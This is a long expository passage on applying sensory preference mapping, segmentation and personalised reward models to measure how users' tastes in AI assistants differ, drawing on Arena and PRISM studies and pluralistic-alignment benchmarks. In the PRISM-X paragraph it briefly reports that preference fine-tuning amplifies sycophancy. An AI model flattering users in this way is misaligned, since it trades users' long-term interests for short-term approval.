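For one of A's supporters, the coordinates predict a centred liking for A of $0.71 \times 3.54 - 0.41 \times 0.82$, which is 2.17 after allowing for rounding. Adding back the average of 5.83 gives the original score of 8. The two groups' arrows point in opposite directions along the A–C dimension, and both tilt slightly towards B.

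A leaderboard of mean ratings would give A 5.5, B 6.5 and C 5.5. Subtracting the overall average leaves −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33, the same pattern as on the smaller dimension. The leaderboard therefore keeps 5% of the variation and discards the 95% that would help someone choose. A leaderboard of pairwise votes would keep none of the variation, because the six people split three to three on each pair of assistants.

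### Centring and missing ratings

The analyst can also subtract each assistant's average, a step called double centring. In the example, this removes the dimension that favours B and leaves only the difference between A and C. In *Interpretation, validation and segmentation of preference mapping models*, Gasperi, Rødbotten and Næs (2014) found this particularly useful for showing differences between consumers in two studies of apple and raspberry juice.

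After double centring, however, an arrow shows how a person's taste differs from the average rather than which assistant they prefer. Suppose people rate one assistant 9 and another 5 on average, while Marta rates them 8 and 7. Her arrow points towards the second assistant, although she prefers the first. To recommend an assistant, an analyst has to add the assistants' average ratings back.

Some analysts also divide each person's scores by their standard deviation, so that people who use a wide range of the scale don't dominate the map. This gives everyone equal weight, including people who barely noticed a difference and whose scores are mostly noise.

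The decomposition needs a complete table, but people rarely try every assistant. Filling each gap with the person's average rating assumes they would find the untried assistant middling. A better method is to start with rough guesses, fit the map, replace the guesses with the map's predictions, and repeat until the predictions stop changing. The predictions are still limited by how many ratings there are. In the Compusense wine study, each person rated three of the twelve wines. Three ratings give only two independent differences, which are just enough to place that person's arrow on a two-dimensional map, with no data left to check it.

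The reason ratings are missing also matters. If people try only the assistants they expect to like, the map will underestimate how much they dislike the others. The tester should therefore choose which assistants each person tries.

### How noise can look like structure

A map of n assistants can have at most n − 1 dimensions, so a two-dimensional map of three assistants reproduces any ratings perfectly, including random ones.

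With more assistants the fit is no longer perfect, but it can still look impressive. If 60 people rated ten assistants at random, there would be nine dimensions. The first two would account for about 35% of the variation on average, compared with 22% if all nine were equal, because they are by construction the directions in which the noise happens to be largest. The assistants would be spread across the map, and an analyst could find plausible names for both axes.

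A permutation test shows how much structure to expect from noise. It shuffles each person's liking scores among the assistants, much as a panel leader shuffles assessors' scores. The six people in the example have 46,656 possible shuffles, and only 228 of them (0.5%) put at least as much of the variation on the first dimension as the real table's 95%. That figure is therefore unlikely to be luck, but it is less remarkable than it sounds because the shuffles average about 68%.

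Passing this test doesn't show that people's tastes differ. If everyone agreed that A was best and C was worst, the first dimension would pass easily and all the arrows would point the same way.

In a more useful test, the analyst hides some of the ratings, fits the map to the rest and predicts the hidden ones. The analyst then compares these predictions with simpler ones based only on how generously each person rates and how popular each assistant is. If the map predicts no better, its arrows contain nothing useful about individuals. The analyst can add dimensions one at a time until the predictions stop improving. If people rated the assistants in two sessions, the analyst can also check whether each person's arrow points the same way both times.

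Even sound data can produce different maps in different software. Yenket (2011), in *Understanding Methods for Internal and External Preference Mapping and Clustering*, compared four statistics programs on data about paint, milk and fragrance. The programs placed products at different coordinates even when they used the same method. Some differences of this kind are harmless. For example, flipping a dimension left to right doesn't change any prediction. But Yenket found that the interpretation of a map could also change when the consumers' tastes were mixed, and recommended checking any map against the original scores.

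### Dividing people into segments

A company that can make only three soups may want to divide its customers into three segments. A common method is k-means clustering, in which the computer places three centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its members. It repeats the last two steps until nobody changes group.

The resulting groups can be less uniform than they look. Yenket found that most computer clustering did not group people by the products they preferred. Grouping people by hand, using their most and least liked products, gave more uniform segments. This was partly inevitable because those products defined the groups. A person's favourite may also change from one day to the next. Yenket and Chambers (2017), in *Influence of cluster analysis procedures on variation explained and consumer orientation*, found that maps of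 the more uniform segments were better but still misrepresented some likings.

To test whether segments recur, the analyst can cluster the same people twice, using likings from different prompts or different days. For every pair of people, the two results either agree about whether they belong together or they don't. If $R$ is the share of pairs on which the results agree, and $E$ is the share expected by chance, the adjusted Rand index is

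$$\frac{R - E}{1 - E}$$

It is 1 when the groups are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

Clustering can produce the same segments repeatedly even when people don't fall into distinct types. Suppose people's taste for long answers is spread evenly from −1 to 1. A clustering algorithm set to find two groups will split them near 0 every time, and the groups' averages will be about −0.5 and 0.5. Replacing each person's taste with their group's average still accounts for 75% of the variation, even though there is no gap between the groups. Two users at −0.05 and 0.05 land in different groups, though each is much closer to the other than to their own group's average. An analyst can test for this by clustering simulated people drawn from a smooth spread of tastes and checking whether the gap between the real groups is clearer than the gap between the simulated ones.

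The market researcher Howard Moskowitz is the best-known advocate of segments. In *Sensory Segmentation*, Moskowitz (1992) compared groups based on what people said they liked with groups based on how their liking rose or fell with a product's measured qualities. The second set of groups differed more and were often "polar opposites". He suggested that populations might contain a few basic "preference genotypes". But clustering is designed to find groups that differ, so opposite groups are weak evidence for types unless very few people fall between them.

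Moskowitz is famous for his work on pasta sauce. According to Bunk, a history website, people spent two hours rating bowls of sauce from 1 to 100 for Campbell's, which owned the Prego brand. Most people's preferences fell into three broad groups: plain, spicy and extra-chunky. No supermarket sold an extra-chunky sauce at the time, and over the next decade the new category was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to Prego.

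The account quotes Campbell's head of market research at the time, so it is reasonable evidence that the company found a gap in the market, but poor evidence that people come in three types. It gives no ratings and no test of whether the groups recurred, and it also reports that everyone had a slightly different idea of the perfect sauce. Chunky sauce could have sold just as well if the taste for chunks varied smoothly from person to person. Segments were useful either way because Campbell's had to settle on a few recipes. An assistant can adjust its answers for each user, so there is less reason to assign each person to the nearest type.

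### The same idea in reward models

Developers often train assistants with a reward model, which learns from people's choices to score any response. An ordinary reward model gives each response the same score for everyone. Several research groups have instead described responses on a few shared dimensions and given each person their own weights on them, which amounts to internal preference mapping for choices instead of ratings. A neural network computes a response's position on these dimensions from its text, so the method also works for responses that nobody has rated.

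The closest match to a preference map comes from Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. For person $i$, prompt $x$ and response $y$, the reward is

$$r_i(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \lambda_i^j\, \phi^j(x,y)$$

The network computes the response's coordinates $\phi^j$, and the weights $\lambda_i^j$ are the person's arrow. As in the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two responses' rewards is the log-odds that the person prefers the first to the second.

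Suppose the shorter of two answers scores 1 point higher on the brevity dimension and the two match on every other dimension. Marta, whose weight for brevity is 1.5, would choose the shorter answer 82% of the time, while Daniel, whose weight is −1.5, would choose it 18% of the time.

Training starts with a singular value decomposition of the table of choices. The computer then adjusts the weights and the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible, with a penalty on large weights. For a new user, it keeps the network fixed and estimates only that user's weights, which takes 10 to 20 comparisons. The next comparison is always the pair of responses whose outcome is most uncertain given the answers so far. Fifteen comparisons chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

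An arrow implies that more of a quality is always better, or always worse. That is a poor description of someone who likes 200 words better than either 80 or 400. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, allow for this by giving each person an ideal point, so that the response closer to it tends to win. The ideal point $a_i$ is a weighted average of $K$ shared prototypes $p_k$:

$$a_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik}\,p_k, \qquad w_{ik} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_{ik} = 1$$

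$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = h\left(\lVert f(y_2)-f(a_i)\rVert^2 - \lVert f(y_1)-f(a_i)\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $f$ is a learned map of responses that takes the prompt into account, and $h$ turns a difference in squared distance into a probability. A second version replaces distances with directions that depend on the prompt. Both versions represent each person as a blend of the prototypes, so the model fails for anyone whose taste lies outside the prototypes' range.

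*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) introduced variational preference learning, which predates reward factorization. A network takes a few of a person's choices and estimates a hidden list of numbers $z$ that describes their taste, along with how uncertain the estimate is. The reward $r(y,z)$ can depend on $z$ in any way, not only through a weighted sum, and the gap between two rewards again predicts the choice.

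The table shows how well each method did with new choices or new users.

| Method | Whose preferences | Comparisons per new user | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational preference learning | Two simulated types, one valuing helpfulness and one honesty | 2 to 8 | Predicted 76% of choices, compared with 47% for one shared reward model |
| PAL, using directions | Artificial preferences for longer or shorter summaries | 10 | Predicted 92% of choices, compared with about 55% for earlier methods |
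| Reward factorization | 84 simulated users, each with two traits | 10 | Scored 83, compared with 80 for variational preference learning and 59 for PAL |
| Reward factorization | 28 human volunteers | 15 | Personalised answers beat GPT-4o's default answers 67% of the time |

In the third row, a score of 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect. But the paper calls these scores AUC (a measure of how well a model separates preferred from rejected responses) in one place and win rates in another.

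The simulated users are a fair test of whether a method can find a few dimensions of taste when they exist, but they can't show that real tastes have so few. Shenfeld and colleagues built their 84 users from seven attributes, such as length, so a few dimensions were bound to describe them well. They also found that using more than six dimensions helped little on PRISM, the collection of conversations with people in many countries. But PRISM's participants mostly judged different responses from one another, so the researchers used language models to supply the missing judgments. *From Weights to Words* (2026) found no such levelling off in any of four kinds of choice, including moral dilemmas and responses from language models, and no set of 10 or 15 dimensions accounted for most of the variation.

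The volunteers' judgements are better evidence. Each volunteer judged 30 pairs of answers without knowing that the first 15 would be used to learn their weights and the last 15 to test them. The 95% confidence interval for the win rate runs from 57% to 77%, so people probably preferred the personalised answers. The result is more impressive because the shared dimensions came from the simulated users. However, the volunteers never saw answers personalised for somebody else. If most of them liked more detail than GPT-4o gives by default, for example, they might have preferred another volunteer's answers just as much.

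### Personal weights on real choices

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, made this comparison using real people's recorded choices. They split each person's weights into a part that everyone shares, $\bar{w}$, and a personal part, $\delta_i$:

$$r_i(x,y) = e(x,y)^\top V(\bar{w} + \delta_i)$$

Here $e(x,y)$ is a list of numbers that an existing reward model produces for the response, and $V$ contains the shared dimensions. Setting $\delta_i$ to zero shows how much the personal part contributes.

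Personal weights added almost nothing to the predictions. The study used data from 200 people in Community Alignment, who had a median of 225 comparisons each, and 1,029 people in PRISM, who had far fewer. In Community Alignment, the shared weights predicted about 67% of new choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model. Removing the personal weights changed the accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. In both datasets, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than a randomly chosen stranger's. For 60 new users, personal weights learned from 5 to 50 comparisons never predicted choices better than the shared weights, and with five comparisons they were slightly worse.

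The method can find individual tastes in some conditions. With simulated users, each user's own weights beat a stranger's by 40 percentage points. When the researchers planted two opposite tastes in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. But they defined the planted tastes using the same numbers that the model uses as input. If those numbers leave out what real users disagree about, such as whether a joke is funny, the method could pass both tests and still miss those differences. Noise in people's choices also makes a weak personal taste harder to detect.

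The study also shows why testing on new choices matters. When the researchers reran an earlier low-rank method, it fitted 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but predicted only 61% of new ones. Its published results had been much higher because the software stored each rejected response with brackets and quotation marks around it, so the model could pick the winner from the punctuation. Correcting this formatting error reduced its accuracy on new choices from about 98% to 59%.

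Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) had a similar result in an early version of *PAL*, with real annotators who chose between summaries. Their model predicted 59.3% of choices with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. They suspect that strict instructions about what makes a good summary removed most of the differences between annotators. A study of individual fit should therefore ask people which response they prefer, without giving them a list of criteria.

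Scarce data is another possible reason. PRISM participants had fewer than six conversations each on average, as Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, point out. They represent each person's taste as a range of possible values instead of a single estimate. If each choice $m$ suggests a value $\mu_m$ with variance $\sigma_m^2$, the combined estimate is

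$$\mu = \frac{\sum_m \mu_m/\sigma_m^2}{\sum_m 1/\sigma_m^2}, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_m 1/\sigma_m^2}$$

Clear choices count for more than doubtful ones, and the range narrows as choices accumulate, so the estimate of a user's preferences is much less certain after five choices than after fifty. The method predicted choices better than its competitors on three datasets, including PRISM.

*PRISM-X* (2026) found more encouraging results with real people, who consistently preferred models fine-tuned on PRISM preferences in blind tests. Such fine-tuning can improve a model for everyone as well as fit it to individuals. The paper also warns that this fine-tuning amplifies traits such as sycophancy, which people may reward in a short test but may serve them badly over months of use.

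## Explaining preferences by measured behaviour

The dimensions of an internal map come from people's likings alone, so the analyst has to guess what each dimension means. In external preference mapping, the descriptive panel first scores each assistant's responses on attributes such as warmth and hedging, and the analyst then fits each person's liking to those scores. The fit might show that Marta's liking falls by half a point for every extra point of hedging. The analyst could also use it to predict how much she would like a new assistant once the panel had scored it.

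### Lines and ideal points

The simplest version fits a straight line. If $x_{jr}$ is assistant $j$'s average panel score on attribute $r$, then person $i$'s liking for that assistant is

$$Y_{ij} = a_i + \sum_r b_{ir}\,x_{jr} + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is a constant, $b_{ir}$ is the person's weight on the attribute and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is error. A positive weight means that more of the attribute is always better, which is often wrong. XLSTAT's *Preference Mapping in Excel tutorial*, from a maker of statistics software, points out that liking for saltiness or temperature can rise to a best level and then fall. An ideal-point model allows for this by adding a squared term:

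$$Y_{ij} = a_i + \sum_r \left(b_{ir}\,x_{jr} + c_{ir}\,x_{jr}^2\right) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

The curve for an attribute turns at $x = -b_{ir}/(2c_{ir})$. This turning point is an ideal if $c_{ir}$ is negative and an anti-ideal, the level the person likes least, if $c_{ir}$ is positive (Candel, 2001, *External Analysis of Preferences*).

Suppose the panel scores three assistants 2, 5 and 8 for warmth, and Marta rates them 5, 8 and 5. The average warmth is 5 and her average liking is 6, so the slope of the best straight line is

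$$b = \frac{(-3)(-1) + (0)(2) + (3)(-1)}{(-3)^2 + 0^2 + 3^2} = \frac{0}{18} = 0$$

An analyst who stopped there would conclude that Marta is indifferent to warmth, and would predict a liking of 6 for every assistant. But her liking drops by three points when an assistant is too cold or too warm. The ideal-point curve passes through all three ratings:

$$Y = 8 - \tfrac{1}{3}(x-5)^2 = -\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{10}{3}x - \tfrac{1}{3}x^2$$

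With $b = 10/3$ and $c = -1/3$, her ideal warmth is 5. For a new assistant with a warmth of 6, the curve predicts a liking of 7.7.

The perfect fit is not evidence for the curve, because a curve with three parameters can fit any three ratings exactly. If Marta gave the warmest assistant a 7 on another day, her estimated ideal would move to 5.75. The curve is also unreliable outside the range she has tried. For a warmth of 10, it predicts a liking of −0.3.

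With more than one attribute, a curve can bend in more ways. XLSTAT lists four versions of the model. The last column of the table shows how many numbers an analyst must estimate for each person on a two-dimensional map.

| Version | What it allows | Numbers per person |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | More is always better, or always worse | 3 |
| Circular | An ideal point, with liking falling equally fast in every direction | 4 |
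| Elliptical | An ideal point, with liking falling faster along one dimension | 5 |
| Quadratic | An ideal on one dimension that depends on the other, such as a preference for warmth only in short answers | 6 |

Applying the quadratic version directly to thirteen attributes would require 105 numbers per person. Analysts therefore usually compress the panel's scores into two dimensions first, with the same decomposition that produces internal maps. However, Yenket notes that some people respond to a minor attribute that the first two dimensions leave out.

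According to *Liking Product Landscape*, researchers seldom use the elliptical and quadratic versions in practice. XLSTAT's own example suggests why. It fits the four versions to 99 consumers' ratings of ten potato crisps, after sorting the consumers into nine groups. The vector version was best for seven groups, and only four of the nine groups had a statistically significant fit of any kind. One of those four had an anti-ideal point, so the analyst learned what its members disliked but not what they wanted. (The tutorial's author simulated the panel scores for teaching, so the example says little about real crisps.)

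Chen and colleagues observe in their work on PAL that training a reward model in the ordinary way amounts to assuming a single ideal point for everyone. PAL drops that assumption, but its learned dimensions have no names, so an analyst can't tell which one, if any, represents warmth.

### Fitting one person at a time

Candel tested how well external mapping predicts liking for a food left out of the fit. The foods left out were veal, chicken and a meat substitute. The data came from 847 Dutch consumers who rated seven products, including pork and fish, on 17 attributes. Candel reduced these attributes to four dimensions: sensory quality, convenience, specialness and natural production.

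Fitting each person separately produced squared errors roughly 5 to 50 times larger than predicting the same average liking for everyone. Each fit had to estimate at least five numbers from six or seven ratings, so it mostly reproduced the noise in them.

Candel's preferred method, multilevel analysis, splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part, as Eldagla and colleagues did with reward models. It assumes the personal parts follow a bell curve, and shrinks them towards zero for people whose ratings contain little information. The method reduced squared errors by 3% to 11% compared with giving everyone the same weights, and by 9% to 16% compared with dividing people into four segments. Most of the predictive power still came from what people had in common. The segments were only weakly separated, and adding them to the multilevel model didn't improve its fit, which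 suggests that tastes varied smoothly.

Nearly everyone wanted more sensory quality, convenience and specialness than any of the meats offered. Some people, about 5%, had an ideal within the range of the products, but only for natural production. However, the attributes included "good quality" and "tastes good", which a descriptive panel would have rejected as words of praise, and people naturally want more of them. The consumers also scored the attributes themselves, so someone may have called veal tender because they loved it. A panel's scores for warmth or hedging would be a harder test, and more of the ideals would probably fall inside the range.

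### When to use each map

An internal map can pick up anything that divides people. If half the users dislike an assistant's jokes, the split will appear on the map even if nobody scored humour. But the map doesn't show why people differ, and it can't place a new assistant until people have rated it. An external map labels its directions and can place a new assistant from panel scores alone, but it can't explain a preference for something the panel didn't measure.

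*Descriptive sensory analysis and consumer preferences of bean sauces* reports a typical gap in explaining preferences. One of three consumer segments liked brown, coarse sauces and disliked lumpy, salty ones that tasted of fried bean stew. In the other two, none of the panel's attributes was significantly related to liking. Those consumers may have cared about something the panel didn't measure. They may equally have preferred a middle level of some attribute, as Marta does for warmth, which the method could have missed because it fitted straight lines.

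Even a strong relationship between a measured behaviour and a person's preferences identifies only a possible cause. If the warmest assistants also write the longest answers, someone who dislikes long answers will appear to dislike warmth.

| | Internal map | External map |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | People's likings | The panel's attribute scores |
| Can show | Any difference in taste that the ratings contain | Which measured attributes go with a person's liking |
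| Main weakness | Leaves the dimensions unnamed | Misses attributes nobody measured |
| New assistant | People must rate it first | The panel's scores are enough for a prediction |
| Best for | Finding out whether and how people differ | Deciding what to change, or which untried assistant to recommend |

Yenket cites a review by van Kleef and colleagues that recommends a similar division of labour for food: internal maps for marketing staff looking for new products, external maps for technologists adjusting the recipe, and both where the two groups work together. Yenket warns against making recommendations from an external map alone when the data are complicated, and advises checking the panel's original scores.

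In a study of assistants, the internal map should come first. If it predicts held-out ratings better than each assistant's popularity does, the analyst can look for panel attributes that line up with its dimensions. MacFie did this with apples, in an example that Yenket reproduces. Consumers' likings placed the apples on the map, and the panel's scores linked the popularity of Royal Gala and Braeburn to hardness, sweetness and acidity. If an attribute lines up with a dimension, the analyst can fit lines and curves relating liking to that attribute, predict people's liking for assistants left out of the fit, and test whether the attribute affects liking by editing responses so that only it changes. If no attribute lines up, the panel should read the responses at the two ends of the dimension and look for a word missing from its vocabulary.

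Food companies also use external maps to design products. *Validation of Optimization Methods for Sensory Characteristics Using Rate-All-That-Apply and Intensity Scales* describes a method in which the analyst marks the region of the map that each consumer would find acceptable and overlays the regions. The spot where most of them overlap represents the ideal product. An assistant that adapts to its user could instead aim for the middle of that person's own region.

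### Thirteen features and 115,396 votes

The fullest AI counterpart to an external map is the November 2026 study by Fradkin and colleagues, who also measured how much responses vary between draws. They used 115,396 English-language Arena votes from mid-2024 and mid-2025 to estimate what voters want, and kept another 12,921 to test the estimates. In place of a trained panel, programs measured thirteen features of every response:

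- its length and reading ease
- its numbers of numbered lists, bulleted lists, headings and bold phrases
- whether it contained tables, emoji or links
- whether its tone was positive or negative, and whether it hedged assertively or tentatively, as judged by a language model

A second language model, GLM 5.2, scored each response's accuracy from 0 to 10. Leaving out some smaller terms, the value of a response to user $i$ is

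$$V = \delta_m + \sum_r \beta_{ipr}\,x_r - \beta^A_{ip}\,L(s)$$

Here $x_r$ is the amount of feature $r$ and $\beta_{ipr}$ is the user's weight on it for prompt $p$. This weight is the sum of an average weight, an adjustment for the kind of prompt and a personal deviation. $L(s)$ is the loss from an accuracy score of $s$ instead of 10, and $\beta^A_{ip}$ is how much the user minds that loss. $\delta_m$ is any advantage of model $m$ that the features don't explain. As on a leaderboard, the first response's value minus the second's is the log-odds that the user picks the first.

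A food researcher would calculate each person's weights from that person's ratings. Fradkin and colleagues couldn't, because Arena links only some votes by the same voter, mostly those cast in one sitting. They instead treated every vote as separate and estimated how widely the weights vary among all voters.

One vote from each person can be enough to estimate how much people differ, because a spread of tastes affects how predictable the votes are. Suppose one response's greater accuracy gives it a 1-logit advantage, so 73% of people choose it. Now suppose either response also has a table, which raises its appeal by 2 logits for half of all users and lowers it by 2 for the other half. The more accurate response then leads by 3 logits in one half and trails by 1 in the other, so it wins 95% of the first half's votes and 27% of the second's, or 61% overall. If accuracy predicts votes less well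 whenever exactly one response has a table, the estimate attributes the drop to differing tastes for tables.

Accuracy mattered most to voters. An average user would pick a response scoring 7 for accuracy over an otherwise identical one scoring 3 in 73% of comparisons, but would pick a perfect score over a 7 in only 57%. Accuracy mattered less on prompts whose winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted. An estimated 16% of users gave accuracy no weight, although the data fit just as well if 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers. Some of this apparent indifference may be error by the judge, GLM 5.2. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored a sample of the same responses, its scores agreed with fewer than half of GLM 5.2's scores in the middle range.

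Tastes in style varied more. The table compares two responses that are identical except for one feature.

| Response with the feature | Average user picks it | Users with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly three times as long | 60% | 9% |
| Has a table | 54% | 42% |
| Has emoji | 52% | 46% |
| Hedges tentatively | 48% | 37% |

The last column is calculated by assuming that personal weights follow a bell curve. For tables, the average weight is 0.16 logits and the standard deviation is 0.78. A weight of zero is therefore 0.21 standard deviations below the average, and 42% of a bell curve lies below that point. The figure for hedging is calculated the same way but is less certain, because the estimated spread of the hedging weights is imprecise.

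These estimates suggest that a pooled score is a reasonable guide to taste in length but a poor one for tables and emoji, where nearly half the users want the opposite of what the average user wants. However, the model fits straight lines, so it can't represent an ideal point. If Marta likes 200 words best, she will choose the longer of two very short answers and the shorter of two very long ones. In a straight-line model, those choices could look like they came from two people with opposite tastes, so some of the apparent disagreement may be a shared preference for a middle amount.

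### What a good match is worth

Fradkin and colleagues then estimated how much users would gain from responses that fit them. They collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts and created simulated users with tastes drawn from the estimated spread. A program called a router chose which answer each user received. They compared its choices with always serving the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the ten models for the average user. The win rates below come from slightly different sets of prompts.

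| How the system chooses the response | Predicted win rate against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|
| Best of ten models' responses for the average user | 54% |
| Best of the ten for this user, with tastes known | 65% |
| Best of the ten for this user, with tastes learned from 40 comparisons | 60% |
| One model per user for every prompt, with tastes known | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions in the user's tastes | 68% |
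| Best for this user of six models' responses, with and without instructions | 77% |

Information about the user adds far more than the prompt alone. But much of the 65% win rate comes from having ten responses to choose from. When the router still used the user's tastes but chose among ten responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, it won 61% of the time. In logits, that is about two-thirds of the gain from choosing among ten different models.

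The 55% figure is the relevant one for someone deciding which assistant to subscribe to. The model predicts that 53% of users would be better off with an assistant other than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the average benefit of giving everyone their best match is small because, for many users, the best few assistants suit them about equally well.

The tastes behind those matches are also partly unexplained. Besides the thirteen features, the statistical model lets users differ in their liking for reasoning models and for models with a large context window, which can take in a lot of text at once. If users differed only in these two tastes, 47% would have a different best model from the average user, compared with 27% if they differed only in their tastes in style. The votes were blind, so voters cannot have been choosing models for their context windows. They were presumably responding to some unmeasured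 behaviour that such models share.

The researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro at most four plain requests based on each simulated user's strongest tastes, such as keeping the answer short and leaving out emoji. These responses were no better than ordinary ones for the average user, and slightly worse for a randomly chosen other user. The benefit therefore came from matching the individual's tastes rather than from a general improvement in the responses. Real users' tastes would have to be learned, and instructions based on 40 comparisons recovered 63% of the gain.

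The same estimated tastes were used to write the instructions and to score the results, so the check is not fully independent. It mainly shows that Gemini followed the instructions. Links also account for 42% of the gain, and a link raises the score even if it is broken. If links added nothing to the score, the win rate for instructions would fall from 68% to 61%, slightly below the 64% for choosing among ten models.

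### Choosing before the answer exists

Collecting ten answers to show one is inefficient, so the researchers also tried choosing a model before it wrote an answer. Predicting each model's response from the prompt gave a win rate of 50%, no better than always using Gemini 2.5 Pro. Choosing one model for each user based on 40 past comparisons gave 53%, and combining the two methods gave 54%.

The router that sees the responses gains much more because it can evaluate what each model wrote. It can detect that Grok added a table this time, or skip an answer that came out badly. Before generation, a router has to predict the response, but a model's responses to the same prompt vary, and the predictions were poor even for a model's typical response. Much of a prompt's effect on appeal is also the same for every model's answer, so it doesn't help the router choose between models.

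The researchers estimated how much each problem mattered by replacing their forecasts with each model's average over four other draws. A router that knew the user's tastes then captured 65% of the gain available after generation, compared with 41% using the forecasts. About 35% of the gain therefore depends on seeing the particular draw, so no forecast can capture it. Better forecasts could close some of the gap between 41% and 65%. Variation between draws matters less for a user's tastes, because they apply to a model's usual behaviour over many prompts.

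### Lasting tastes or passing ones

All of these gains are predictions, since Fradkin and colleagues collected no new votes and no real user has compared the routers' choices. The simulated users also keep the same tastes from prompt to prompt, and the data can't confirm that real users do. As with the votes on Gemini 4 Carbon and Kimi K3, 42% of people may dislike tables, or everybody may dislike them 42% of the time. In the second case, a user's 40 past comparisons wouldn't help predict the next one, and the router's win rate would be no higher than the 53% it achieves before any feedback, instead of 60%. Fradkin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also note that newer models have overtaken all of those they studied, and they consider their method more important than the exact gains.

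*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used several conversations from each person, which the Arena analysis lacked. It studied 29,347 ratings by 1,396 PRISM participants and measured twelve features of each response. People differed consistently in how they weighted some features, especially length, but each person had too few conversations for these weights to be precise enough to be of much use. Personal information improved predictions of new choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of what everyone likes improved them by 1.11. The paper also reports that in PRISM-X, which brought back 530 participants two years later, training on a person's own preferences gave only marginal gains over training on pooled ones.

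Before the conversations, participants in the study rated how much they cared about qualities such as creativity and factuality. Those who put a quality first tended to favour models that other participants had found strong on it, but they didn't favour responses that scored higher on a program's measure of the same quality. A trained panel that scores what readers perceive might therefore explain choices better than counts of words and headings. A simple count did work well for length, though. People who had asked for shorter answers in their written comments, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings.

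These results make it likely that some tastes last, but they don't show how much of the variation in Arena votes comes from lasting tastes. Fradkin and colleagues suggest following the same users over a longer period. In one possible experiment, 300 people would attend four sessions, two weeks apart, and choose the response they prefer from each of 20 pairs of short responses per session. The two responses in a pair would have the same content and differ in one feature, such as length, hedging, or the use of a table or emoji. Each session would use new texts, apart from a few hidden repeats to measure inconsistency.

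Person $i$'s weight on a feature in session $t$ can be written as

$$w_{it} = \bar{w} + u_i + d_{it}$$

where $\bar{w}$ is the average weight, $u_i$ is the person's lasting deviation and $d_{it}$ is a passing one. If the passing deviations and the errors in different sessions are unrelated, the covariance between a person's weights in two sessions equals the variance of $u_i$. The variance of the Arena weights for tables is $0.78^2$, or 0.61. If the covariance in the experiment were 0.30, about half of that spread would be lasting, and 39% of people would have a lasting taste against tables. If it were only 0.06, the figure would be 26%.

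The second part of the experiment would test whether people notice the benefit. Each participant would submit ten new prompts, and a current model would answer each one twice, once with instructions based on that participant's earlier choices and once with instructions based on a stranger's. Participants would then choose the answer they preferred without knowing which was which. With 3,000 choices, the win rate would have a standard error of about one percentage point, or somewhat more because each person makes ten choices. If people chose the stranger's version as often as their own, the covariances from the first part would help show whether their tastes hadn't lasted or the instructions didn't reflect them.

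## Using individual measurements to evaluate pluralistic alignment

Even if people's tastes last, a developer still has to decide what an assistant should do about them. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it. Suppose someone asks whether landlords should have the right to refuse tenants with pets.

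- An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from whatever view the user specifies, such as an animal lover's.
- A distributionally pluralistic model, asked many times, gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

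Steering is the closest of these to individual fit. If 56% of users want short answers and 44% want long ones, an assistant that matches this distribution by writing short answers 56% of the time would give users the length they prefer only $0.56^2 + 0.44^2 \approx 51\%$ of the time on average. Always writing short answers would raise this to 56%, and steering by each user's instructions could raise it to 100%.

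### Covering the range of views

To test Overton pluralism, a tester needs two groups of judges and a list of the views people hold. People who hold a view rate how well a response represents it, because they know it best. Trained assessors mark which views the response contains, without saying which ones they share. If the assessors find a view that its holders say is missing, the response probably states it weakly or unfairly.

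Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field, recommend two measures:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{views in both the response and the list}}{\text{views in the list}}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{\text{views in both the response and the list}}{\text{views in the response}}$$

If validity weren't measured, a model could score well by inventing views. If people hold six views and a response gives four of them plus one that nobody holds, its coverage is 0.67 (four of six) and its validity is 0.80 (four of five). A reasonable pass condition is coverage of at least 0.8, counting only views that at least 5% of people hold, and validity of at least 0.9.

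No model in the main benchmark comes near that coverage. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,208 Americans to write their views on three questions each, from a set of 60. Participants rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they represented those views, and voted on each other's statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike, and counted a group's view as covered by a model if the group rated its answer at least 4 on average. Coverage, adjusted for the difficulty of the questions, ranged from 0.35 for Gemma 3-27B to 0.42 for DeepSeek V3. The eight models together reached a coverage of only 0.69.

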